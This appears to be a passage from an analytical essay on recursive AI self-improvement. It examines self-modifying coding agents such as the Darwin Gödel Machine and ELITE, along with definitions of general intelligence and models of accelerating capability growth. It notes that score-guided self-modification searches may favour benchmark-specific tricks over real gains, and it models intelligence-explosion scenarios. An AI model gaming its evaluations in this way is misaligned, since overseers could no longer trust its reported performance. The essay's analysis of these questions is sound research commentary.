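If an agent has 20 parts, five of them faulty, and each task needs four, the chance that all four work is 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent. When the agent fails, any of the four parts could be at fault. Suppose it also fails a second task that shares only two parts with the first. If one shared fault explains both failures, a random guess between the two shared parts is right half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for a guess among the original four.

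Two failures can have separate causes, and then comparing them points to the wrong place. The proof that comparison helps assumes that this does not happen. In experiments, changes to the scaffold alone still raised the Polyglot score of a fairly small language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent. The same scaffold scored 96.9 per cent with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although that number does not show how much the scaffold added to what DeepSeek could already do.

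A rise of more than 40 points with frozen weights is substantial, but its likely explanation is awkward for premise 3. The small model probably already had most of the understanding of code that it needed, and a better working procedure let it use that understanding. A person who starts testing her programs before handing them in may improve almost as much, with the same brain.

### Doing without the benchmark

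All of these searches kept or favoured agents according to their scores, so the agents may have become better at the benchmark rather than at programming. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, ELITE, that searches without scores. ELITE looks for weaknesses in its own code, proposes seven improvements, and applies each one to a separate copy of the same parent agent. It discards any version that fails basic checks, such as whether it runs. It then reads the remaining versions to work out which changes complement, duplicate or contradict each other, and writes a compatible selection into one new agent.

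For example, one version in an early round could read the full output of a long command, and another used the exit code, which shows whether a command succeeded. The combined agent could do both, whereas a system that picked a single winner would have lost one of these abilities.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do. All three started from the same scaffold and used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The scores are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over three runs:

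| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 4.9 | $8 |

The two older systems had used the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks in the first column to guide their searches, so those scores partly reflect tuning to the same tasks. On the other two benchmarks, they barely improved on the starting agent or did slightly worse. ELITE had no access to benchmark results, but it improved on the starting agent on all three benchmarks and came within two tasks of the best score in the first column.

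This is the best evidence that gains from such searches can be specific to the benchmark, but it does not apply equally to every case. With a second language model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, both older systems gained six points on SWE-bench Verified, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained eight on Polyglot, though each was run only once. In the original experiments, the agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved on SWE-bench also doubled the first agent's score on Polyglot. A weak model in a crude scaffold may benefit from almost any sensible tool, while a stronger one has less to gain from general improvements and more from tricks that suit particular tasks.

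ELITE also weakens the objection that self-modification works only where results are easy to score, because an agent that understands programs can judge a change by reading it. But the agent's judgement was far from perfect. In the round that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, one of the seven versions solved only 3.3 per cent of the tasks, and the combined agent did slightly worse than the best single version. Two later rounds made the agent worse. When the researchers removed the basic checks, the average score over the three benchmarks fell to 52 per cent, about eleven points below the starting agent's.

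Reading works for scaffolds because their code is legible and language models have learned a lot about what makes a good programming tool. Neither advantage would help much with a new algorithm in the weights, because nobody can yet read weights the way ELITE reads Python, and no textbook describes a faculty for code.

### Changing the weights

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a language model helps to retrain itself. Given a passage of text, the model writes a *self-edit*, which is training material based on the passage and, optionally, settings for the training. A standard procedure then adjusts the model's weights to fit that material. Next, the model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. If it does well, reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write similar self-edits.

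After training directly on the passages, the model answered 33.5 per cent of the questions. Once SEAL had learned to write useful self-edits, training on them raised this to 47 per cent. Training on material written by GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, was less effective.

The student's memory still works the same way, and so did SEAL's. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up that uses a different method, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that rebuilds the scaffold. But both projects let the model choose only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applied. In the question-answering test, the model mostly gained knowledge of the passages.

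Still, a system of this type might be the most realistic way to make premise 3 true, because it would not have to know the algorithm beforehand. The modular addition network learned the circular method without a description of it, using only examples of sums and a suitable learning rule. In the same way, a model could set itself millions of exercises about what programs do, check the answers by running the programs, and train until a general method formed.

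One difficulty is deciding how long to continue training that has not yet helped. SEAL's reward comes from a quiz after each update, so it favours training that improves results immediately. The modular addition network kept doing badly on new sums while the circular method was developing. A system that chose its exercises by their immediate results would have dropped that training long before it worked.

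### A learning rule that people did not write

In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that a machine had discovered a rule for reinforcement learning that did better than the rules people had designed. The researchers had many copies of a game-playing agent learn a range of games. Each agent's network chose moves and produced extra predictions that nobody had assigned a meaning. A second network, which acted as the learning rule, used what had happened in the game to determine how the agent should change both its moves and its predictions. The researchers adjusted this second network so that agents trained by it would earn more reward.

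The rule discovered using 57 Atari games outperformed hand-designed rules on those games. It also did well on other sets of games that were not used to discover it. The extra predictions contained information about coming events, such as large rewards, although no one had told the system to predict these events.

This is a much deeper change than a better editing tool. It supports the idea that automatic search can improve on people's designs for learning and find useful quantities that the designers had not specified. But people built the outer search, chose the games and kept the search procedure fixed, so the agents did not find the rule for themselves. The rule is also a general method for learning from rewards, whereas Yudkowsky's example calls for an algorithm that exploits the structure of programs.

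### The price of a score

A computer can easily score a game or run the tests in a programming benchmark. Without such automatic scoring, a self-modifying system may need a person to judge its results. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could examine and rewrite its own rules of thumb. According to the survey by Ren and colleagues, Schmidhuber argued in 1987 that its success had depended heavily on the user, who interpreted its results and pruned unproductive rules. Modern systems have automated much of that work, mostly in fields where a computer can mark the answers.

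Programming is one of the easiest fields in which to test changes, because an agent can run a program and check what it does. But how much work a test takes depends on what the agent is changing. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested 80 edited scaffolds, each of which it could run straight away. If each edit had changed the language model's architecture, the search would have had to train up to 80 new models. Early tests could use small models, as they do in ordinary research, though an algorithm that works in a small network may not be the one that matters in a large one.

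A benchmark score also cannot distinguish a better algorithm from a better habit. Retrying a task five times and spotting the bug immediately may both raise the score by ten points. Retrying is much easier to discover, so a search guided only by scores will probably find it first. To favour new ways of understanding code, the researchers would need tests on which extra attempts hardly help, such as programs with so many execution paths that they can be analysed only by using an invariant.

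### Whether any system has done it yet

No published system has clearly given itself a specialised cognitive algorithm in Yudkowsky's sense. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors meet the bare definition if the scaffold counts as part of the agent, since they wrote themselves procedures that are useful only for programming and that now run whenever the agents work. But these procedures resemble tools that programmers have long used to show selected lines or replace a piece of text, and such tools do not perceive what the code does. None of the reported edits resembles the faculty Yudkowsky described or gives an agent a way of understanding programs that people lack.

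The other results each supply a different part of what premise 3 requires. SEAL influenced its own weights but mainly acquired facts. The DeepMind search found a new learning algorithm for agents that did not control the search. The modular addition network developed an algorithm specialised for one domain, from data that people had chosen. Combining these would mean letting a system direct its own training towards a new method and continue until the method formed. That would be expensive, but there is no known reason it should be impossible, so the "could" in premise 3 seems reasonable.

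The lack of a clear case is also weaker evidence than it might appear, because few researchers have searched the weights of self-trained models for new algorithms. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, and they do not publish everything they try.

A system that acquires a faculty for code in this way may know less about its own workings than the AI Yudkowsky imagined, which would redesign itself with full knowledge of its machinery. The system would have chosen the exercises and perhaps the learning rule, but the algorithm would have formed in its weights, which it could read no better than we can. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added numbers by carrying the one, but its weights used another method, and a model that had trained itself to see bugs might be just as wrong about how it saw them.

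## Whether specialised algorithms add up to greater generality

An AI that trained itself to see bugs would be a better programmer but no more general. Premise 4 of Yudkowsky's argument is that a system able to give itself new algorithms across many domains would be more general than people. Whether this is so depends on how the system gets each new algorithm and how anyone could compare its generality with ours, though the premise sounds almost true by definition.

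### The chess computer, the collection and the maker

Three kinds of machine could each outperform people at something. A chess computer like Deep Blue wins at a single game. A *collection* contains a thousand superhuman programs and a switch that sends each problem to the right one. A *maker* may begin with very few specialisms, but when it meets an unfamiliar domain, it studies the domain, builds a suitable algorithm and keeps it as part of itself.

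The chess computer is less general than a person. The collection is harder to judge, because it could do a thousand things better than anyone and might be no help with another task. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a computer that consists only of programs for the usual kinds of IQ-test question. It might get a respectable score and be nearly useless at anything else. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet explains that when an engineer studies a puzzle and writes a program to solve it, the intelligence is in the engineer. The program only records her solution, so it lacks her ability to work out a different puzzle.

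A thousand programs may also work badly together. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post on LessWrong, scores imaginary minds out of 100 for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and multiplies the scores to get each mind's power. A mind with scores of 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500, as does one with 5, 100 and 5. If combining them in one brain gave scores of 21, 21 and 5, the result would have a power of only 2,205. The numbers are invented, but the difficulty of combining abilities is real. One commenter considers planning an expedition like Columbus's, which means dividing time between charming royalty for money and inspecting the ships. Even if one program were excellent at charm and another at inspection, neither would determine how to divide the time.

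It is odd to call a mind general because of its specialised algorithms. The oddity clearly goes away only if the mind can make such algorithms itself, because only then does it have what Yudkowsky called a kind of general ability, and nobody has to list its domains beforehand. Another commenter on the 2014 post similarly suggests that the closest thing to a module for general intelligence might be one that acquires skills by generating more specialised modules.

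People can also develop new specialised algorithms for thinking, to a limited extent. A child who learns to read acquires a brain region tuned to written words, which people did not have before writing was invented. Premise 4 therefore requires that the machine can develop specialised algorithms that people can't, or can develop them with much less effort.

Some evidence suggests that human specialisms have to fit the mental machinery we already have. Chollet mentions a puzzle in which people draw the shortest route through all the dots on a map. With few dots, people quickly find routes close to the best possible. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than a simple rule that picks the farthest point each time. The two tasks look almost the same, but only the first resembles finding one's way around. People are also good at packing flat shapes together, much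 worse at packing in three dimensions and effectively unable to do it in four. A maker might not share this limit.

### Adding up performance in every environment

Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their mathematical version, an *agent*, which could be a person or a program, sends actions to an environment, which sends back observations and a reward. A game of chess can be an environment, and so can a maze. The agent's score is

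Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where the sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent *π* can expect in that environment. *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments therefore count for more, and each extra bit of description halves the weight.

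Equal weights are impossible because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justify their choice by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same first four terms, but its fifth is 58. On this measure, an agent that expects simple patterns will usually do better than one that doesn't. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor but welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments.

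Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue would score very low, below a crude program that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. This program would be hopeless at chess, but it would pick up a little extra reward in a vast number of other environments. They are unsure how well people would do. Much of the human brain is set up to process information from human sense organs, so they think people might not score much higher than some learning programs.

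Nobody can run the full test, because no procedure can compute *K* for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test difficult to build. But the weights would cause trouble even if the calculation were easy. Suppose there are only three domains, and a person and a machine score as follows:

| | Negotiation | Carpentry | Programming | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
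|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Machine | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The machine scores higher than the person under equal weights but lower under the other weights. If negotiation and carpentry have the same weight as each other, the machine is ahead whenever programming gets more than about 22 per cent of the total.

Legg and Hutter's rule would produce the weights in the last column if the shortest description of programming were one bit longer than those of the other two. The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language alters any length by at most a fixed amount, which is small for reasonable languages. A few bits are negligible in a long description, but here a single bit determines who counts as more intelligent. Somebody still has to choose the language, and that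 choice affects the weights.

Their measure also ignores how an agent works. If a gigantic table of stored answers succeeded in a wide range of environments, Legg and Hutter would give it a high score. A large enough collection could therefore score higher than a maker. This is reasonable for measuring what a machine can do, but premise 4 is about a machine that can extend what it does.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

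Chollet comes closer to measuring this by defining a system's intelligence as how efficiently it learns new skills over a stated range of tasks. The measure takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new situations differ from that experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled counts as more intelligent.

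In the formal version, an intelligent system is given a task and generates a *skill program* for it, which the system revises during training. The program then has to handle new situations on its own, and its results show how much skill the system put into it. Each of the maker's specialisms corresponds to a skill program, and the collection is only a set of finished skill programs.

Chollet controls for knowledge and experience because either can produce skill without intelligence. For example, a program could store millions of moments from a video game with a good move for each, and respond to any new moment with the move stored for the most similar one. With enough recordings, it could play very well without learning anything that helped with another game. For the same reason, he distinguishes situations that are new only to a system from those that are also new to its developers, who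 might have built in answers to situations they foresaw. A system that designs its own specialised algorithms is partly its own developer, so a fair test would need tasks that neither it nor any human engineer had prepared for.

This measure has a different drawback for premise 4, because a system can learn efficiently without being able to learn many kinds of task. It might learn three subjects very efficiently and be incapable of learning a fourth. Someone has to choose the range of tasks, and Chollet chooses those that matter to people, as the only range we can meaningfully assess at present. A test built on that range would not count a machine's mastery of something people can't do at all. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is nothing more than that.

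A machine could also need more experience than a person to learn a skill and still learn it sooner. If it needed a hundred times as much practice but practised a thousand times as fast, it would be less efficient by Chollet's standard but would finish in a tenth of the time.

### No free lunch

Some critics argue that a highly general intelligence is mathematically impossible, and they cite the *no-free-lunch theorems*. The theorem about search comes from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. It concerns algorithms that look for the best item in a finite set by examining one item after another, without ever examining the same one twice. For any two such algorithms *a* and *b*,

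Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*)

Here *f* is a function that gives each item one of finitely many values, *m* is the number of items examined, and *d* is any sequence of values that an algorithm might have found. The sum runs over every possible *f*. So if all functions are equally likely, every algorithm has the same chance of finding any given sequence, and none finds good items faster than another on average.

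According to a related theorem, if every possible rule connecting questions to answers is equally likely, all learning algorithms have the same expected error on questions outside their training data. This holds for ordinary measures of error, such as the share of wrong answers.

Three closed boxes can illustrate the search theorem. Each box either holds a coin or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. One person opens the boxes from left to right and another from right to left. Over the eight arrangements, each of them finds a coin on the first attempt in four cases, by the second in six and by the third in seven. Someone who chose each box based on what she had already seen would do no better.

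Now suppose that whenever a box contains a coin, every box to its right does too. Only four arrangements are left: no coins, one on the right, two on the right, or three. Even this little structure makes it much better to start from the right, because the first box opened then contains a coin in three of the four arrangements, compared with only one when starting from the left.

The theorems average over all functions equally, and the great majority of these have no useful pattern, but our world does. *No Free Lunch Theorems*, a reference page on the subject, explains that a learning algorithm does well to the extent that it suits the problems it meets. Legg and Hutter reply to critics that the theorems do not apply to their measure, because it gives simple environments more weight. Chollet similarly argues that the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment. An objection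 to premise 4 based on the theorems would also rule out any difference in generality between people and chimpanzees, because both do equally well on average across all possible problems.

The theorems do apply to the maker, because it is still a single algorithm, even with all its procedures for choosing and building specialisms. If all eight arrangements of the boxes were equally likely, opening two boxes would reveal nothing about the third, and the maker would have no evidence for preferring one specialism to another. The maker needs domains whose structure shows up in a sample small enough to study. Many domains seem to be like this, or science would hardly work, but there is no guarantee that all are.

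Hall discusses a related argument about *inductive bias*, the assumptions a learner makes before it receives any data. Stronger assumptions allow faster learning but make the learner less general, so, according to the argument, any usable learner must be limited. A maker can reduce this trade-off by using different assumptions in different domains, but it would still need some assumptions to choose which ones to use.

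### Whether people can already reach everything

David Deutsch objects that people are *universal explainers*, who can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. If he is right, people could understand any subject that a machine could, and better algorithms would only let the machine understand it sooner.

According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk made a similar objection in December 2025. Hassabis and Musk said that the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. A weaker claim is simple to argue for, since someone with a pencil and unlimited paper can carry out any program by hand, including whatever algorithm the maker has just invented.

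But she might not finish. At one step a second without sleep, a trillion steps would take her about 31,700 years, whereas a chip that does a billion steps a second would need less than 17 minutes. Following the steps also wouldn't give her the insight Deutsch has in mind, just as reading an answer off a calculator wouldn't. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines, but they say the question hardly matters because people have finite time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

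Hall calls a mind *universal* if it can go on improving itself without limit, which requires more than being able to build an AI as clever as itself. He also tries to distinguish how fast a mind thinks from what it can learn. He estimates that ten years after someone built an AI equal to a person, the same software would run a thousand times as fast for the same money and could take a college course in ten minutes. Hall finds it hard not to call such a mind strictly more powerful than a human one, though it could learn nothing that the slower version couldn't.

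Hall notes, as evidence against universality, that every animal's learning is limited, that people don't improve themselves explosively, and that programs built to improve themselves, such as EURISKO, had stopped making progress. As evidence for it, he cites Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that can find any regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can run it exactly, but he sees no barrier to ever better approximations.

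He finds the argument from science most convincing. Individual scientists have poor memories and eventually die, but he sees no upper limit on what the scientific community can learn, and it has repeatedly abandoned intuitions people are born with. He concludes that some form of universality is possible. An average person may fall just below it, but a machine with human-level intelligence could imitate the whole community.

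Science has gone far beyond anything our ancestors needed, but the lack of a visible limit is weak evidence that there isn't one. Hall himself points out that individuals are not conscious of what they aren't conscious of, and the same problem seems to apply to science. If there were questions that no human could frame, scientists couldn't identify them.

This makes premise 4 weak if "more general" means a wider reach in principle. Anyone defending it would have to name a domain that people could never enter, even with unlimited time and paper, and show that a machine could. I don't see how anyone could do that convincingly.

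### Adaptable specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, support their case for specialisation with an example from chess. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, is not good at chess, because writing a program that beats him is no longer especially hard. In their view, he only seems good compared with other people, who are all bad at chess.

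They also argue that specialised systems outperform general ones, because finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. Training one network on many tasks can also make it worse at some of them, an effect called *negative transfer*. They therefore want separate AIs for folding proteins and folding laundry.

This is a good argument against training a single undivided procedure for everything. It works less well against a maker, which can wait until it meets a task instead of dividing its effort among all possible tasks beforehand. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that a machine that handles both proteins and laundry won't match the protein specialist unless it recovers specialisation internally, for example with dedicated submodels. Such a machine would have specialised parts inside a more general whole, which is what Yudkowsky proposes.

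Their own goal is *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. They refuse to call it general, because it still covers only a fraction of all possible tasks. But it could learn a wider range of tasks than people can, which makes it more general in the sense that premise 4 needs. Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Yudkowsky on this point is about the word "general".

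### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, object to the comparison itself. They accept that general intelligence is the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, but deny that anyone can reduce it to a single number without making arbitrary choices. They say that any formula for combining scores across domains has an alternative that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. The table of three domains illustrates this.

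They call a mind *familiar* if it thinks as we do and *strange* if it doesn't. They expect AI to remain strange, with superhuman ability in some areas and surprising failures in others. A strange failure is therefore poor evidence of narrowness. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but people also see things that aren't there in optical illusions, and we don't conclude from this that people lack general intelligence.

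I think Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about close cases, but some comparisons don't need a scale. If the machine in the table improved to 0.8 in negotiation and carpentry and kept its 0.99 in programming, it would beat the person in every column, and no choice of weights could reverse the result. They also say that chess machines are narrower than people on almost any plausible measure.

A maker could approach such an all-round lead by working on its own weakest domains, which neither Deep Blue nor the collection can do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will ever lead in every domain. They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as our architecture differs from the machine's. Their forecast is reasonable, but the argument against a single scale doesn't establish it. A maker might also become far broader than people while remaining worse at a few things, and most of us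 would probably still call it more general.

### Reach within a practical time and cost

Premise 4 is worth defending only as a claim about what a system can learn to do well with a practical amount of time and resources. Time matters because, as Legg and Hutter point out, trying a vast number of possible solutions might eventually solve a hard problem but would take very little intelligence.

On this reading, any comparison of generality has to state how much time is allowed for each domain. Suppose a person needs two years to become competent in each of two domains and 300 years in a third, while a machine needs four years in any of them. With three years for each domain, the person can manage two and the machine none. With ten years, the person still manages two and the machine manages all three. With 300 years, both manage all three. Deutsch could be right about the 300-year case and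 Yudkowsky about the ten-year case.

Generality also depends on how much of the work of building one specialised algorithm the maker has to repeat for the next. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, a forum post whose author calls it exploratory and unconfident, contrasts two possibilities. General intelligence might be *compact*, so that a better method for one domain improves performance in many, or it might be an *ensemble* of narrow methods, so that a mind has to learn each new domain more or less separately. The post uses human face recognition as evidence for specialised parts. Some people with brain damage can no longer tell faces apart but can still recognise objects, and more rarely, others can recognise faces but not objects. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces.

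If intelligence is an ensemble, a maker could still be more general than people, but each new domain would need its own data and training. Programming data are easy to obtain because a computer can produce and check them. Developing a specialism for treating a rare disease might require waiting for patients to recover or relapse, and rewriting the maker's code would not speed that up. Success with code therefore gives only limited support to premise 4.

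The comparison also depends on whether a maker is compared with one person or with humanity as a whole. One person is easy to surpass, since nobody can master more than a few fields in a lifetime. Humanity is much harder to surpass, because it divides the work among millions of specialists and builds machines, such as protein-folding programs, for tasks that none of them can do. Chollet grants that pooling people and giving them tools makes them more general, though he thinks the gain is incremental. A maker would have to do better than people who can commission a specialist program whenever they need one. It might do so by building specialised algorithms with fewer resources, or by combining them in one mind, which could plan Columbus's expedition without passing information between specialists. But the algorithms would have to work together without interfering with one another, and nobody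 has yet built a maker on which to test that.

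## Whether skill at programming speeds up capability growth

An AI that could write itself new specialised algorithms would probably start with one for programming, because it would use that skill to write the rest. Premise 5 of Yudkowsky's argument is that this feedback would speed up the growth of the AI's capabilities. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, so some measurements are available to compare with this premise.

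The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design better machines and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky quotes the passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) and remarks that many people have since questioned it.

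Good's argument leaves open how much better each new machine would be. Suppose the first designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, which designs one that is 1 per cent better, which designs one that is 0.1 per cent better, and so on. Every machine improves on its designer, but none is more than about 11 per cent better than the first.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of self-improvement. In *weak self-improvement*, improvements accumulate, but the process that makes them doesn't become more powerful. Natural selection roughly fits this description, since it has produced eyes, livers and brains but still works by mutation and selection, without foresight. In *strong self-improvement*, the process also gets better at making improvements. Yudkowsky expected AI to develop differently from the human mind because even a primitive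 general intelligence would help build the rest of the system, and evolution never had such a tool.

He also divided the development of such an AI into stages, according to how much of the work it does on itself:

1. The AI can tidy up code about as well as an optimising compiler, so it gives its programmers no noticeable advantage.
2. It understands a few of its own components and improves them, but too little to speed up the project.
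3. It does a significant share of the work, while the programmers still supply nearly all the creative ideas.
4. It makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, but they are better at it or have more time.

A runaway process would presumably have to go beyond all four.

By 2013 Yudkowsky was framing the problem as one of *returns on cognitive reinvestment*. A developer can apply computing power or better algorithms to thinking, then use that thinking to produce a better mind. The outcome depends on how much each round of thinking adds to the next. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. Each neutron in the reactor led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, just enough for a chain reaction, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

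The growth was that slow only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were released late, by the breakdown of fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had multiplied by 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of a feedback process depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it returns. For an AI, a faster piece of code might help within the hour, whereas a better chip helps only once a factory has made it.

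Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns shrink so quickly that reinvestment hardly matters. For instance, if 1,000 units of thinking improve the system by the base-2 logarithm of 1,000, it gains 9.97 units, and adding those to the original 1,000 raises the next gain only to 9.98. In an "intelligence combustion", a view he tentatively attributes to Robin Hanson, AI gradually speeds up an economy that already grows by reinvestment, and no single system contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress.

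The argument for the third outcome, an explosion, starts from human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that gains in intelligence do not become exponentially harder. People have also reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers, but they could not enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI might be able to do the equivalent. Yudkowsky admits that his account of evolution is very oversimplified. It also concerns how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, which may be a poor guide to how hard it is for engineers to improve neural networks.

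### Faster coding in a slow project

Programming is only part of AI research. Suppose it takes 40 per cent of the time on a project, and the rest goes on choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. If coding becomes *s* times as fast and nothing else changes, the whole project goes

1/(0.6 + 0.4/*s*)

times as fast. Coding ten times faster makes the research 1/0.64, or about 1.56, times as fast. Instant coding makes it only 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

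A codic cortex might do less than that. If it only doubled the speed of coding, the research would go 1.25 times as fast.

These figures assume that a project always needs the same amount of everything besides coding. But researchers who can produce code with almost no effort will change how they work. They might try five versions of an idea instead of spending a day deciding which is best, or rewrite their software so that the same chips run more experiments. The extra coding can then replace some of the other 60 per cent, and the ceiling of 1.67 no longer holds. But if the five versions all have to wait for the same chips, the researchers gain very little.

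### When each doubling comes sooner

A one-off speed-up is different from a feedback loop that keeps accelerating. The difference shows up in a simple model in which capability is proportional to the total research effort so far, raised to the power *r*:

capability = (total effort)^*r*

Suppose also that the AI does the research, so the effort it supplies each month is proportional to its capability.

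If *r* is 0.8, doubling capability requires 2^(1/0.8), or about 2.38, times as much total effort. Each doubling therefore takes 2.38 times as much work as the one before. But the AI is now twice as capable and works twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2.38/2, or 1.19, times as long. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes only 1.78 times as much work as the last, and so 0.89 times as long. The dividing line is at *r* = 1. If the first doubling takes a year, the next nine go like this:

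| | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth doubling | 0.35 years | 1 year | 4.8 years |
| All ten doublings | 6.3 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |

Taken literally, the model with *r* = 1.2 predicts infinitely many doublings within about 9.2 years, so it must break down before then. With *r* = 0.8, capability still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

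Bottlenecks make acceleration harder. If experiments limit research so that doubling the AI's capability raises effective research effort by only 41 per cent (a factor of the square root of two), then with *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78/1.41, or 1.26, times as long as the last. The loop would then slow down instead of speeding up, and would speed up only if *r* were above 2.

Premise 5, that skill at programming speeds capability growth, could be true even if AI only doubled the speed of progress and then had no further effect. Good's explosion requires an accelerating loop. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper on whether the feedback could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Their discussion appears in *Notes*, a series of informal research updates from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests what AI models can do. Measuring *r* is difficult because AI companies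 have added staff, chips and data while their models have improved.

### AlphaEvolve and its own model family

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models to propose variants of a program, is an early example of such a loop. In May 2025, DeepMind reported that the system had found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. The routine ran 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

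The gap between the two numbers is another case of Amdahl's law. A routine that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time. If that shortened the whole training run by 1 per cent, the routine must have taken up about 5 per cent of the run, and even an instantaneous version would have saved no more than that. Ten further improvements of 1 per cent each would shorten training by about 10 per cent.

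AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit for one of Google's AI chips and found a scheduling rule that recovered, on average, 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. The scheduling rule could help immediately, but the circuit could help only after Google had manufactured the chip.

The loop was therefore real but weak, and it worked entirely through artefacts. The faster routine reduced the computing time needed to train the next Gemini model, but gave the model no new way of thinking about code. DeepMind's figures are well over a year old, and AI companies have since handed much more of their programming to models.

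### Eight times as much code

In *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged (accepted into its software) in May. Before February 2025, the share had been in the low single digits. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024.

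Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the second figure means for research. He concludes that, if a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, coding agents alone make an Anthropic researcher more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he considered. He warns that colleagues at METR disagree and that Claude had checked the mathematics but a second person had not.

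The inference depends on how far code can replace other work. If research needed code and everything else in fixed proportions, and coding had originally taken half the time, then even instant coding could only double the amount of research. It could also only double the amount of useful code, as one reader points out in the comments on Kwa's post. Most of the extra code in an eightfold increase would therefore be of little use. Economists often assume instead that inputs can partly replace each other, so that output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of its original share of the work. Eight times as much code then gives 8^0.4, or about 2.3, times as much research if that share is 40 per cent, and about 1.5 times as much if it is 20 per cent.

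Another commenter says their team can now test more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before.

Anthropic's staff survey of August 2025 also suggests that some of the extra code was low priority. According to the Japanese technology columnist Kawasaki, staff said that 27 per cent of the tasks Claude helped with would not have been done otherwise, including many small fixes that had not been worth anyone's time. Such fixes may make people's work more pleasant without doing much to speed up development of the next model.

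### From code to finished work

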